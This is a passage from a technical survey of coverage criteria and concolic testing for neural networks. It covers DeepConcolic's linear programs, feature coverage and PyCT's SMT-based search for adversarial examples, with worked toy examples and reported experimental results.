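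The relations in the middle of the diagram are weaker than they look, because they hold only for a suitable definition of a large change. Sign-value coverage implies multisection coverage only if the tester defines a large change as "the value lands in section $j$" for each section $j$ in turn, which builds the multisection requirement into the definition. Multisection and boundary coverage do not imply each other, because multisection coverage concerns values inside the training range and boundary coverage concerns values outside it.

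The ordering also applies only to complete coverage, which testers often fail to reach. Sun and colleagues used a solver to generate tests for ten small digit-recognition networks. Sign-sign coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, reaching 100% on two networks.

### Too easy or impossible

A coverage criterion is of little use if ordinary inputs already satisfy it. Odena and Goodfellow cite a finding by Sun and colleagues that 25 randomly chosen images bring a digit network close to 100% neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues built sets of 800 images, some with a single digit and others with up to ten. At a threshold of zero, neuron coverage was 100% for every set, so it could not distinguish a set with one digit from a set with all ten. Once coverage is complete, it also cannot guide a search, because no new input can increase it.

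Sign-sign coverage was just as uninformative on those sets because it was 0% for all of them. Strong criteria can also contain requirements that no input satisfies. Suppose two of the 100 neurons in the example have the same weights and bias. They always switch together, so neither can switch alone, and 100 of the 5,000 sign-sign requirements are impossible. Limiting tests to a norm ball rules out more. The maximum coverage is then below 100%, and the tester usually doesn't know by how much, because deciding whether a requirement is possible can be hard. A score of 87% might mean that the search was poor or that it met nearly every requirement that could be met.

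TensorFuzz's measure avoids impossible requirements, but it has no maximum, so it can't show how much is left to explore. A run that ends with 4,000 stored vectors may have explored most of what the network can do or very little of it, and a smaller $L$ would have given a larger number. The count is still useful for guiding a search and for comparing two runs with the same settings.

The practical course is to measure the coverage of the existing test data before generating new tests. If it is near 100%, the tester needs a higher threshold, more sections or a stronger criterion. If it is near zero, a solver may still raise it, as it did for Sun and colleagues' digit networks. But if coverage stays near zero after a trial run, most of the requirements may be impossible to meet, and a weaker criterion or a shorter list of requirements will give the search a more achievable goal.

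### Recurrent networks and Transformers

All of these criteria were developed for networks that process an input in one pass. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state from each step to the next, so a neuron has a separate value at each step. Guo and colleagues describe several criteria that account for this. DeepStellar groups similar hidden states and records which groups, and which moves between groups, occur in training. It then measures how many of these groups and moves the tests repeat, and how often the tests reach states outside the groups. testRNN includes a criterion that requires a component's value to jump by more than a threshold between two adjacent steps.

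In transformers, the networks behind current language models, it is unclear what should count as a neuron. Their attention modules combine information from all the words in a text, using intermediate vectors called queries, keys and values. Ren and colleagues count the outputs of the attention modules and of the ordinary layers between them as neurons, but leave out the queries, keys and values because these are only used to compute the attention. Another team could reasonably choose differently and get different coverage percentages for the same model.

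MNCOVER, a criterion designed for Transformers, applies the multisection idea to the attention layers. It divides the values seen in training into equal sections, for both the representations of single words and the attention between pairs of words, and ignores the words and pairs that matter least. A newer criterion, causality-aware coverage, treats the network as a graph of causal links between neurons and measures what share of the links can be recovered from the test data alone. Ren and colleagues apply it to only three layers of each model. They leave out sign-sign coverage because it compares every test with every other, which takes too much computation at this scale.

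### The case for structural criteria

A test of ordinary software cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. The argument for covering a network's internals applies the same reasoning to neurons. Sun and colleagues describe neurons in deeper layers as representing more complex features of the input, which the network builds from simpler features in earlier layers. A thorough test suite should therefore include inputs where each feature is present and also test how the simpler features affect the more complex ones. Neuron coverage measures the first, and sign-sign coverage is Sun and colleagues' attempt to measure the second.

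They also connect the criteria to adversarial examples. The small change to the input has to pass through every layer before it can alter the label, so they expect criteria based on large effects between two adjacent layers to guide the search towards unsafe inputs more precisely than comparing only the input with the output.

Coverage may also help with certification. Safety standards for conventional software already use structural coverage as evidence of thorough testing, but developers of neural networks have no equivalent. Sun and colleagues suggest that their measures could contribute to a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and could help developers compare networks. The whole argument for coverage depends on the assumption, stated by Guo and colleagues, that tests which exercise more of a network's behaviour are more likely to expose its errors.

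## Concolic testing toward neuron coverage

DeepConcolic starts with a trained network, a list of coverage requirements and as little as one labelled input. It adds tests until it has met or abandoned each requirement. Sun and colleagues, who presented the tool at a conference on automated software engineering in September 2018, describe earlier tools as tailored to particular criteria. DeepConcolic accepts any requirement that a tester can write in a small logical language. Formulas in this language typically state that one or two inputs exist with certain neuron values, for example that some input gives neuron 7 a sum of at least zero.

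Sun and colleagues note that deciding whether any test suite could satisfy such a formula is NP-complete, so the tool uses heuristics to choose what to try next.

### The loop

1. Run the tests through the network and cross off every requirement that they satisfy.
2. Pick an unmet requirement, together with the existing test that comes closest to meeting it.
3. Compute a new input that is near this test and meets the requirement.
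4. If the new input is valid, meaning that it lies within the chosen radius of a labelled example, add it to the suite and go back to step 1. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
5. If the effort allowed for a requirement runs out, put the requirement on a list of failures and move on.

The loop ends when the tool has met each requirement or put it on the failure list. The oracle compares labels and picks out the adversarial examples only after the loop ends. The search aims only at coverage, whereas DeepXplore's search also looks for inputs on which networks give different outputs.

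The tool puts a requirement on the failure list when it reaches its effort limit without finding an input that meets the requirement. Such an input may still exist, and a later test may meet the requirement by chance, because step 1 checks the whole list.

### Picking the closest test

For neuron coverage, step 2 looks at every test $t$ in the suite and every neuron that no test has switched on, and picks the pair with the largest value of

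$$c_k \cdot u_{k,i}[t]$$

Here $u_{k,i}[t]$ is the sum that neuron $i$ in layer $k$ computes on test $t$, before the ReLU. The sum is negative for every neuron still on the list, so the largest sum is nearest to zero. This step needs no solver, since the tool has already recorded the sums.

The factor $c_k$ makes sums from different layers comparable. If sums go down to −10 in one layer and to −100 in the next, a neuron at −1 in the first layer is a tenth of the way down its range, while a neuron at −2 in the second is only a fiftieth of the way down, so the second neuron is arguably closer to switching on. Sun and colleagues therefore run a large sample of inputs through the network and set each $c_k$ so that the scaled sums have about the same average size in every layer.

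They call the ranking a heuristic and say that alternatives exist. The ranking is based on the assumption that a neuron whose sum is near zero is easy to switch on, and the example below shows how that assumption can mislead.

### The linear program

Suppose that the ranking has picked test $t$ and neuron $i$ in layer $k$. The linear program has a variable for each coordinate of the new input $x'$ and two variables for each earlier neuron, its sum $u$ and its output $v$. (For the input layer, the outputs are the coordinates of $x'$ themselves.) It minimises the distance $d$ under these constraints:

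$$|x'_j - t_j| \le d, \quad 0 \le x'_j \le 1 \qquad \text{for every input coordinate } j$$

$$u_{m,h} = b_{m,h} + \sum_g w_{m-1,g,h}\, v_{m-1,g} \qquad \text{for every neuron the program includes}$$

$$u_{m,h} \ge 0,\;\; v_{m,h} = u_{m,h} \qquad \text{for earlier neurons that are on for } t$$

$$u_{m,h} < 0,\;\; v_{m,h} = 0 \qquad \text{for earlier neurons that are off for } t$$

$$u_{k,i} \ge 0 \qquad \text{for the target neuron}$$

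The first line measures the L-infinity distance and keeps pixel values in range. The second copies the network's weights and biases. The next two lines force every neuron in the earlier layers to stay on or off as it was for $t$, and the last line switches the target on. The program omits the other neurons in the target's layer and all later layers because they cannot affect the target's sum.

Fixing the earlier neurons keeps the constraints linear, but the program then searches only those inputs that share the earlier layers' pattern with $t$.

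### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1, two neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second:

$$u_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad u_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

$$u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u_2) - 0.5$$

A neuron is on when its sum is at least 0. The seed (0.2, 0.6) gives sums of −0.4, −0.2 and −0.5, so all three neurons are off.

The program for the third neuron has no solution from this seed. It must keep the first two neurons off, so both output zero and $u_3$ is −0.5 for any input. The ranking puts the second neuron first anyway, because its sum is nearest to zero. That neuron has no hidden neurons before it, so its program only requires $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. The seed's coordinates add up to 0.8, so the smallest change that meets this constraint raises each by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.7).

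On this new test, the second neuron is on and the first is still off. While that pattern holds, the third neuron's sum is $x_1 + x_2 - 1.5$, so the coordinates must add up to 1.5 to switch it on. They now add up to 1, so each has to rise by 0.25, which gives (0.55, 0.95).

| Test | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Distance from parent | Distance from seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6), the seed | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.5 | | |
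| (0.3, 0.7) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (0.55, 0.95) | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The failure from the seed therefore proved very little, because the program searched only the quarter of the input square that the seed's pattern covers. Over the whole square, 5/16 of inputs switch the third neuron on. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Sun and colleagues write that linear programming returns a suitable pair of inputs as long as one exists, but this is true only among inputs with the fixed pattern.

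The ranking doesn't help here, because the third sum is −0.5 at both the seed and (0.3, 0.7). The two tests tie, although the program has a solution only from (0.3, 0.7). The tool may well try the seed first and fail before trying the other test.

The distance from the seed can also add up over several steps. Both steps in the example are shorter than 0.3, the limit that Sun and colleagues used for adversarial examples under L-infinity, but the last test is 0.35 from the seed. With a limit of 0.3, the validity check would reject that test unless it was within 0.3 of another labelled example. No input within 0.3 of this seed switches the third neuron on, so the tester would need another seed or a larger limit.

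The solutions also sit exactly on the boundary, with a sum of 0 for the target neuron, because the program makes the smallest change that meets its constraints. Rounding can then leave the neuron off in the real network. The later version's minimum step size moves new inputs away from their parents, but not necessarily past this boundary, so it is worth running each new input through the network to confirm that the target is on.

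### Programs for sign-sign and boundary coverage

For sign-sign coverage of a condition neuron $i$ in layer $k$ and a decision neuron $j$ in layer $k+1$, DeepConcolic takes an existing test $t$ as one half of the required pair of tests and computes the other half, $x'$. With $s_{k,i}(x)$ for whether a neuron is on or off, the new pattern has to satisfy

$$s_{k,i}(x') \neq s_{k,i}(t), \qquad s_{k+1,j}(x') \neq s_{k+1,j}(t)$$

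$$s_{k,h}(x') = s_{k,h}(t) \;\text{ for } h \neq i, \qquad s_{m,h}(x') = s_{m,h}(t) \;\text{ for } m < k$$

The formula that Sun and colleagues print for this pattern omits the condition on the rest of layer $k$, which their text requires. Each line becomes linear constraints as before. For a given decision neuron, the ranking picks the condition neuron whose scaled sum is smallest in absolute value, since that neuron needs the least change to switch.

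In the small network, this program succeeds where the one for neuron coverage failed. The third neuron is the decision, and the first two are its conditions. The second neuron is closer to switching than the first (0.2 from zero, compared with 0.4). Starting from the seed, the program has to switch the second neuron on, keep the first off and switch the third on, and its solution is (0.55, 0.95). It activates the third neuron in one step because its constraints require a change in the previous layer's activation pattern.

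For boundary coverage, the program pushes a neuron's sum outside the range $[l, h]$ seen in training. It keeps the pattern of $t$ and adds one constraint for whichever end is closer:

$$u_{k,i} > h_{k,i} \quad \text{if } h_{k,i} - u_{k,i}[t] < u_{k,i}[t] - l_{k,i}, \qquad \text{otherwise} \quad u_{k,i} < l_{k,i}$$

Suppose that $u_2$ ranged from −0.6 to 0.4 in training. At the seed it is −0.2, which is closer to the lower end, so the program lowers both coordinates by 0.2, to just past (0, 0.4), where $u_2$ drops below −0.6. Sun and colleagues say that the program preserves the activation pattern, but this presumably doesn't apply to the target neuron, because a neuron that has to stay off could never exceed a positive upper bound.

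### Changing as few pixels as possible

A linear program cannot minimise the L0 distance, so DeepConcolic uses a different search for that norm. Ruan, Wu and colleagues developed this search in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) to find the smallest number of pixels that must change to alter a network's label.

L0-TRE tries a grid of values between 0 and 1 for each pixel of an image in turn, leaving the other pixels unchanged. For each pixel, it records the value that most lowers the network's confidence in the current label. It then sorts the pixels by the size of this drop and applies the best change, then the best two, and so on until the label changes. Finally, it looks for changes it can undo without restoring the original label.

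If single pixels are not enough for a precise answer, the method repeats the search with pairs of pixels, then triples. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels but 306,936 pairs, so the work grows steeply as the groups get larger. The method keeps this manageable for small groups by running all the grid points through the network in one batch on a graphics processor.

To increase neuron coverage, Ruan and colleagues replace the goal of changing the label with that of activating an inactive neuron. (Their printed condition swaps the old and new inputs, but the text makes the intended order clear.) The same approach works in principle for the other criteria, but Sun and colleagues found that it took too much computation for sign-sign coverage and left that combination out of their results.

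The L0 search isn't tied to one activation pattern, because it runs the network on each candidate instead of describing the network with constraints. In the small example, if $x_2$ stays at 0.6 and only $x_1$ increases, the third neuron switches on once $x_1$ reaches 0.75, with both earlier neurons on. The search can therefore activate the third neuron in one step from the seed by changing a single input, whereas the linear program needed two steps. However, that input must change by at least 0.55, which puts the result far outside an L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around the seed.

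### Lipschitz coverage

Lipschitz coverage concerns how sharply the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $c$ if

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| \le c\, \|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of inputs. With a constant of 2, for instance, moving the input by 0.01 can move the output by at most 0.02. A small constant limits how much a small perturbation can do, and some verifiers work better when they know one. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard, so Sun and colleagues try to refute a proposed value instead.

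They divide the input space into small regions and write one requirement for each region $X$, which a test suite meets if it contains a pair with

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\| - c\,\|x_1 - x_2\| > 0, \qquad x_1, x_2 \in X$$

Such a pair proves that $c$ is too small. Their formula has the values of layer 1 in place of $f$, but they must mean the output layer. Layer 1 is their input layer, so the formula as written would compare the input distance with itself and give a ratio of 1 for every pair.

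Complete Lipschitz coverage is usually impossible, since a region where $c$ is a valid bound contains no pair of inputs that violates it. Meeting a Lipschitz requirement disproves the claim that $c$ is a valid bound for the network in the region being tested, whereas meeting a neuron requirement shows only that the tests have exercised the neuron.

To find a pair, DeepConcolic uses compass search, which needs no gradients. From the current point, the search tries a step up and a step down along each input coordinate and moves if the objective improves. If no step helps, it shortens the step and tries again. The tool applies this in alternating stages around a seed $t_0$:

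1. Find a $t_1$ within distance $\Delta$ of the seed that makes the output differ as much as possible from the output at $t_0$.
2. Hold $t_1$ fixed and find a $t_2$ within $\Delta$ of the seed that makes the output differ as much as possible from the output at $t_1$.
3. Put $t_2$ in the place of $t_1$ and repeat the second stage, until the ratio stops growing.

At every move, the tool also checks whether the ratio of output distance to input distance exceeds $c$, and stops as soon as it does.

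The search maximises the output difference because this is simpler than maximising the ratio. In the first stage the two inputs are at most $\Delta$ apart, so the ratio is at least the output difference divided by $\Delta$, and increasing the difference raises this lower bound. But the pair with the largest ratio may be closer together than the pair the search finds. For example, if $u_3$ in the small network is the output and $\Delta$ is 0.3, the first stage searches around the seed (0.2, 0.6) and finds (0.5, 0.9), where the output is 0.4 higher. The distance is 0.3, so the ratio is 1.33. The pair (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.9) has the same output difference over a distance of only 0.2, so its ratio is 2. If the second stage starts from the seed, it cannot increase the output difference, and the search ends without refuting a constant of 1.5.

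Sun and colleagues tested constants from 0.01 to 20 around 50 handwritten digits and 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, comparing their search with up to a million random pairs per image. They give figures for one digit, on which the random pairs reached a ratio of at most 3.23 and most were below 2. The search reached 10.38, with most of its pairs between 3.5 and 10. It also did much better than random pairs on the other images.

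A ratio of 10.38 proves that the network's true constant is at least that high, so a developer who had assumed a constant of 4 from a million random pairs would have greatly underestimated it. Random sampling is a weak baseline, though, because two random 784-pixel inputs hardly ever differ in the direction to which the network is most sensitive. A search that follows the network's gradients would have been a stronger baseline.

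### Coverage and adversarial examples in the experiments

Sun and colleagues compared the neuron coverage of DeepConcolic and DeepXplore, starting both from a single random image. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepConcolic reached 97.60% under L-infinity and 95.91% under L0, while DeepXplore's three modes reached between 80.77% and 82.68%. On CIFAR-10, DeepConcolic reached 84.98% under L-infinity and 98.63% under L0, while DeepXplore reached 77.56% with lighting changes, 81.48% with occlusion and 83.25% with blackout.

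DeepConcolic achieved higher coverage in every case, but under L-infinity on CIFAR-10 its lead over DeepXplore's blackout mode was less than two percentage points. The starting conditions also favoured DeepConcolic, since DeepXplore normally begins with many images. DeepXplore finished within seconds, while DeepConcolic had up to 12 hours. Because 25 ordinary images can bring a digit network close to complete neuron coverage, DeepConcolic's result of 97.60% is better evidence that its solver can reach chosen neurons than that the testing was thorough.

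Ruan and colleagues report neuron coverage of 98.95% on MNIST and 98.63% on CIFAR-10 for L0-TRE. They describe this as much higher than DeepConcolic's coverage, but their table includes only DeepConcolic's L-infinity results. Under L0, DeepConcolic uses Ruan and colleagues' algorithm and reaches the same 98.63% on CIFAR-10, so the comparison is between two norms.

The next table gives the share of DeepConcolic's tests that were adversarial examples. Sign-sign coverage has no L0 results because of its cost.

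| Criterion | MNIST, L-infinity | CIFAR-10, L-infinity | MNIST, L0 | CIFAR-10, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% | 0.53% | 5.59% |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% | – | – |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% | 0.09% | 4.13% |

No coverage criterion does best in every case. On MNIST under L-infinity, the share from neuron coverage was about 70 times that from boundary coverage, but on CIFAR-10 the share from boundary coverage was nearly ten times that from neuron coverage. The shares also depend heavily on the norm, and Sun and colleagues conclude that designers should examine coverage criteria under several distance metrics.

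The rows are also not strictly comparable, because the runs for neuron coverage started with one image, while those for sign-sign and boundary coverage started with 1,000 images and targeted only some of the neurons.

The 0.02% for sign-sign coverage is surprisingly low compared with the results in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. That paper also used linear programs that minimised the L-infinity distance, on ten small digit networks, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of its sign-sign test pairs were adversarial. The two studies used different networks and starting images, and may have counted adversarial examples differently. A several-hundredfold gap under the same criterion, norm and dataset suggests that such details can matter more than the criterion, and that a single published percentage is a weak basis for choosing one.

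### What single runs of the later version show

The tutorial by Berthier and colleagues includes logs from the 2021 version that record how coverage grows from one test to the next on a network that classifies small pictures of clothing. Under L0, 100 attempts produced 92 tests and raised neuron coverage from 36.5% to 56.9% of 26,916 neurons. Each test activated about 60 new neurons on average, although each attempt targeted only one.

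Under L-infinity, they limited the run to the first layer, because the linear program grows with every layer it encodes. Ten attempts produced ten tests and raised coverage from 37.49% to 37.84%, a gain of 75 of the layer's 21,632 neurons. The two runs cover different layers, so the rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap makes sense, because the linear program stops as soon as it reaches its target and so newly covers few other neurons, while the L0 search can turn a pixel from black to white.

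Progress on sign-sign coverage was slower still. Starting from 100 images, the linear program produced three tests in ten attempts, raising coverage from zero to 0.003%. For this criterion, the later version also offers a relaxed method that uses gradients and lets a chosen share of the condition neurons change sign, instead of exactly one. With the share set to 10%, ten attempts raised coverage to 1.37%. The 1.37% is for an easier criterion, because a sign change in the decision neuron can no longer be attributed to a particular condition neuron.

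In one log, a single random input gave 99.4% neuron coverage on the smartphone sensor data. Most layers in that network have the ReLU built in, so the tool reads only the values after it, which are never negative. Because the tool counts a value of zero as on, it counted every neuron in those layers as on. A tester who gets almost complete coverage from one input should check which values the tool is reading before drawing conclusions about the network.

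### Covering learned features instead of neurons

The later version can also target patterns across many neurons. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) argue that a single neuron has no clear meaning on its own and that testing should aim at the features a layer has learned.

To find these features, they run training data through the network and apply a standard statistical method to each layer's values, such as principal component analysis. It looks for the few directions in which the values vary most, each of them a weighted sum of neurons. They treat each direction as a feature and divide its range into intervals. A test suite covers an interval if a large enough share $\varepsilon$ of its tests falls there, and feature coverage is the average over all features:

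$$\frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{f \in V} \frac{\text{number of intervals of } f \text{ that the suite covers}}{\text{number of intervals of } f}$$

where $V$ is the set of features. Because coverage of an interval depends on a share of the tests, it can also be lost. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, one test is enough to cover an interval in a suite of 100 but not in a suite of 200.

A second criterion, feature-dependence coverage, is based on combinations of intervals in successive layers. It is analogous to sign-sign coverage for neurons. Berthier and colleagues store the probabilities for both criteria in a Bayesian network, a graph whose nodes are the features and whose links show which features in one layer may depend on features in the previous layer.

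This greatly shortens the list of requirements. In the tutorial's clothing example, three features in each of three layers, with five intervals each, give 45 requirements instead of 26,916. But the three features captured only 16.6% of the variation in the first of these layers, 18.6% in the second and 46.7% in the third, so complete coverage would give little information about the rest of the network's behaviour.

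The linear program changes only slightly. A feature is a weighted sum of neuron values, so the condition that it lies between $a$ and $b$ is a pair of linear inequalities, which replace the constraint on the target neuron. The tool starts from the test whose feature value is closest to an edge of the target interval. For max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values, it requires the maximum to come from the same neuron as in the starting test.

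In practice, however, the solution often misses its target. The program returns an input that should land in the interval, but when the tool runs it through the network, the feature value is somewhere else, sometimes further away than at the start. Berthier and colleagues attribute this to information lost in reducing a layer to a few features. Their printed constraints suggest another cause, because they describe the ReLU more loosely than the original program does:

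$$v \ge u, \qquad v \ge 0$$

These allow an output larger than the network would produce. In the small network, the solver could leave the seed unchanged and give the first neuron an output of 0.5, even though its sum is −0.4. The third sum is then 0 in the program, so the solver reports success without changing the seed, although the third neuron's sum in the real network is still −0.5.

Berthier and colleagues tried two remedies. The first keeps an input that misses its interval as a starting point for later attempts, as long as it is closer to the target than its parent was. The second holds the layer's other features at their previous values. This brought new inputs closer to their targets overall on a simple digit network, but made hardly any difference on a similar network with a max-pooling layer.

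The feature coverage experiments consisted of 360 runs of the tool on digit networks, each with up to 100 attempts and between 10 and 1,000 starting images. Between 10% and 60% of the attempts produced a test. Coverage rose in jumps, separated by long stretches where new tests added nothing. Most of the adversarial examples appeared in the first 30 to 40 attempts, and most came from runs that included intervals beyond anything seen in training. Those intervals resemble the targets of boundary coverage, so a tester who mainly wants adversarial examples could start with them.

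The choice of search method also matters for features. In the clothing example, 100 starting images covered 39 of the 45 intervals. Ten attempts with the linear program produced five tests but covered no new intervals, while ten attempts under L0 produced four tests, one of them adversarial, and covered four more intervals. On the sensor data, 100 attempts with the linear program added 74 tests, but coverage stayed at exactly 40%. Because a run can produce many tests without raising coverage, the tester should watch the coverage figure and try another norm or more seeds if it stays flat.

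## Concolic testing of the network's decision with an SMT solver

DeepConcolic computes inputs that switch chosen neurons and checks the labels only after the search ends. In *Constraint-based Adversarial Example Synthesis*, Yu, Chi and Chen (2024) extended PyCT, a concolic tester for Python programs, to neural networks. PyCT looks for a changed label from the start. It runs the network on an input, uses a solver to find another input that takes a different path through the code, and stops as soon as the label changes.

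### A network as plain Python

Neural networks normally run on numerical libraries, which PyCT cannot follow because a library call returns an ordinary number with no record of how it depends on the input. *ConcoLixir* (2026), which presents a newer concolic tool from the same research group, describes the same problem in ordinary Python programs.

Yu and colleagues therefore rewrote each layer as loops over single numbers. The inputs that the solver may change are called free inputs, and every number that depends on one is stored as a pair of its current value and a formula. If a free pixel $x$ is 0.2, PyCT stores it as $(0.2,\; x)$, and a neuron that doubles it and subtracts 1 outputs $(-0.6,\; 2x - 1)$. All other inputs stay ordinary numbers.

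When the code compares such a pair with something, as a ReLU does in `if u < 0`, PyCT records the result. As in ordinary concolic testing, it then negates this latest comparison in the path condition and adds the resulting formula to a queue. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver finds values that satisfy the formula or reports that none exist. The solver may return any solution, whereas DeepConcolic's linear program returns the closest one.

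The three-neuron network from the previous section can illustrate the loop. Fix $x_2$ at 0.6, leave $x_1$ free between 0 and 1, and suppose that the label depends on whether the third neuron is on. The first two sums are then $x_1 - 0.6$ and $x_1 - 0.4$. At the seed, where $x_1$ is 0.2, both are negative, so PyCT queues two formulas:

$$x_1 \ge 0.6 \qquad\qquad x_1 < 0.6 \;\wedge\; x_1 \ge 0.4$$

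Suppose the solver returns 0.6 for the first formula. Both neurons are now on and the third sum is $2x_1 - 1.5$, or −0.3, so the label stays the same. This run adds one formula with no solution and another that simplifies to $x_1 \ge 0.75$. If PyCT solves formulas in the order they were added, it reaches $x_1 \ge 0.75$ on its fourth solver call, and the label changes. If it had tried that formula right after the second run, it would have needed only two calls. In a network with thousands of comparisons, the order can determine whether the search succeeds in time.

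PyCT uses the solver to find an input that follows a different path, without requiring the label to change. It then runs the network on that input to check whether the label has changed.

### Results on small networks

Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no branches, so Yu and colleagues added some solely to give the solver conditions to negate. Their sigmoid code has four branches, which all return the same expression.

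The PyCT experiments tested four digit-classification networks, with 678 to 3,050 parameters, on 100 images each. The solver could change one pixel at first, then 4, 8, 16 and 32 for images whose label had not changed. PyCT changed the label of 1% to 4% of the images with one pixel, depending on the network, and 53% to 73% with up to 32.

The figures above are for pixels chosen with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a network's output. With random pixels, the success rate was only 2% to 12%. The order of the formulas also mattered, but no order was best for every network. On an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, taking the oldest formula first succeeded on 60% of images, compared with 4% for taking the newest first. On the smallest convolutional network, taking the newest first did better, succeeding on 87% of images compared with 53% for the oldest first.

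Tracking formulas also makes each run of the network very slow. On an LSTM for film reviews with 53,301 parameters, a run took about 890 seconds on average with one free input and 20,798 seconds (almost six hours) with ten. With 100 free inputs, none of seven test cases completed a run within 12 hours. PyCT did not change the label of any review.

Yu and colleagues also compared PyCT with DeepConcolic on 1,000 digits. On the smallest network, PyCT changed 71.1% of the labels using up to 32 pixels, while DeepConcolic changed 7.2% under the L-infinity norm. DeepConcolic's successes took about 5 seconds on average, and PyCT's took about 5 minutes when 32 pixels could change.

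DeepConcolic's success rate depends heavily on the norm. In *Concolic Testing on Inference Decision Logic of Neural Network Models*, Hong, Yu and colleagues ran both tools on a digit network with the same number of parameters. DeepConcolic changed the label of 94 out of 100 images under L0 but only one under L-infinity, while PyCT changed the label of 39 by altering at most eight pixels in each. DeepConcolic's L0 images were visibly altered, so its higher success rate came from a much looser limit on how far an image could change.

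### Where attention has branches

Hong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness*, extended PyCT to the attention layers of Transformers. An attention layer receives a list of tokens, which can be words or parts of an image, and computes a query vector $Q_t$, a key vector $K_t$ and a value vector for each. It then scores every pair of tokens and applies the softmax function, which turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1:

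$$S[t,u] = \frac{Q_t \cdot K_u}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad P[t,u] = \frac{\exp(S[t,u] - m_t)}{\sum_v \exp(S[t,v] - m_t)}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors and $m_t$ is the largest score in row $t$. The output for token $t$ is the average of all the value vectors, using these weights.

Subtracting $m_t$ does not change the weights, because the same factor cancels from the numerator and denominator. Programmers include it because the exponential of a large score can overflow. But finding the largest score takes a loop of comparisons, which are the main source of branches in the attention layer. When the row maximum moves, a different token receives the most weight but the softmax formula stays the same, whereas a ReLU switch changes the linear formula that the network computes.

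PyCT also cannot express exponentials in the formulas it gives the solver. It replaces each exponent with its current value, so the attention weights become constants. These constants are wrong once the free input changes, so PyCT can miss inputs that would change the label. It cannot report a false success, because it runs the original network on every candidate.

### A run on a toy Transformer

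Hong and colleagues give an example with two tokens, each a single number. The first is the free input $v$, which starts at 2, and the second is fixed at 1. Without the division by $\sqrt{2}$, the example's weights give $3(v+1)^2$ and $6(v+1)$ as the first row of scores, and $6(v+1)$ and 12 as the second.

At $v = 2$, the first row is 27 and 18 and the second is 18 and 12. The first entry is the larger in both rows, so PyCT queues the opposite of each comparison:

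$$6(v+1) > 3(v+1)^2 \qquad\qquad 12 > 6(v+1)$$

The inequality for the first row holds for $v$ between −1 and 1, and the one for the second row holds for any $v$ below 1. Because the second row comes later on the path, its full formula also requires the first row's comparison to come out as before, which excludes the values between −1 and 1. That leaves every $v$ of −1 or less, and the solver returns −3. The second row becomes −12 and 12, so its maximum moves, and the toy network's label changes from 9 to 8.

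The same example shows how inaccurate the constant weights can be. At $v = 2$, the second token gives 98.6% of its weight to the first. PyCT uses that figure for every value of $v$ in its formulas for later layers, but at $v = -3$ the true share is less than a millionth.

### Which branch to try first

The new element in Hong and colleagues' method is the order of the queue. They try to put branches that matter to the network's decision first, and they measure this with SHAP values for the neurons inside the network. Let $g_o(U)$ be the average value of output $o$ when the neurons in a set $U$ keep their values for the seed and the other neurons in the layer take their values from 30 background images. The SHAP value of neuron $j$ in a layer of $d$ neurons is its average effect on that output when it joins such a set:

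$$\Phi_{j,o} = \sum_{U \not\ni j} \frac{|U|!\,(d - |U| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big(g_o(U \cup \{j\}) - g_o(U)\big)$$

The sum has $2^{d-1}$ terms, so the tool only estimates it. For networks with connections that skip layers, it uses a gradient-based measure that takes less computation. A neuron's influence is the average size of its SHAP values over all outputs, and a branch's influence is the average influence of the neurons its comparison affects. PyCT calculates these once per seed, before the search.

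Influential branches often come late in the network, where the formulas are long and slow to solve. The priority of a branch $b$ therefore also depends on the number $L_b$ of conditions before it on the path:

$$\text{priority}(b) = (1 - \alpha) \log_{10}(\text{influence}(b) + 10^{-12}) - \alpha \log_{10}(L_b + 1)$$

The score depends only on influence when $\alpha = 0$ and only on path length when $\alpha = 1$. Hong and colleagues use 0.6 in their main experiments. With this value, a branch with influence 0.1 after 999 conditions scores $-0.4 - 1.8 = -2.2$, while one with influence 0.01 after 99 conditions scores $-0.8 - 1.2 = -2.0$. PyCT tries the branch with the shorter path first, although it has a tenth of the influence.

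### One free coordinate and 900 seconds

Hong and colleagues tested five networks on the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10. PyCT had 900 seconds per image and could change one input coordinate (one of a pixel's three colour values) to anything between 0 and 1. The baseline was differential evolution, which uses only the network's outputs. It keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them at random and retains those that work best.

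| Network | Parameters | Labels changed: differential evolution | Labels changed: PyCT | Mean time: differential evolution | Mean time: PyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer | 395,609 | 4 | 46 | 867 s | 470 s |
| Transformer, 2 layers | 396,769 | 8 | 54 | 830 s | 272 s |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 108,262 | 9 | 40 | 820 s | 327 s |
| ResNet18 | 11,183,562 | 21 | 85 | 712 s | 500 s |
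| VGG16 | 14,995,146 | 33 | 75 | 603 s | 439 s |

PyCT succeeded in 300 of the 500 cases and differential evolution in 75. In 236 cases only PyCT succeeded, and in 11 only differential evolution did, so chance cannot explain the gap. Running a concolic tester on a network with 15 million parameters is also an achievement, given how slow PyCT was on the LSTM for film reviews.

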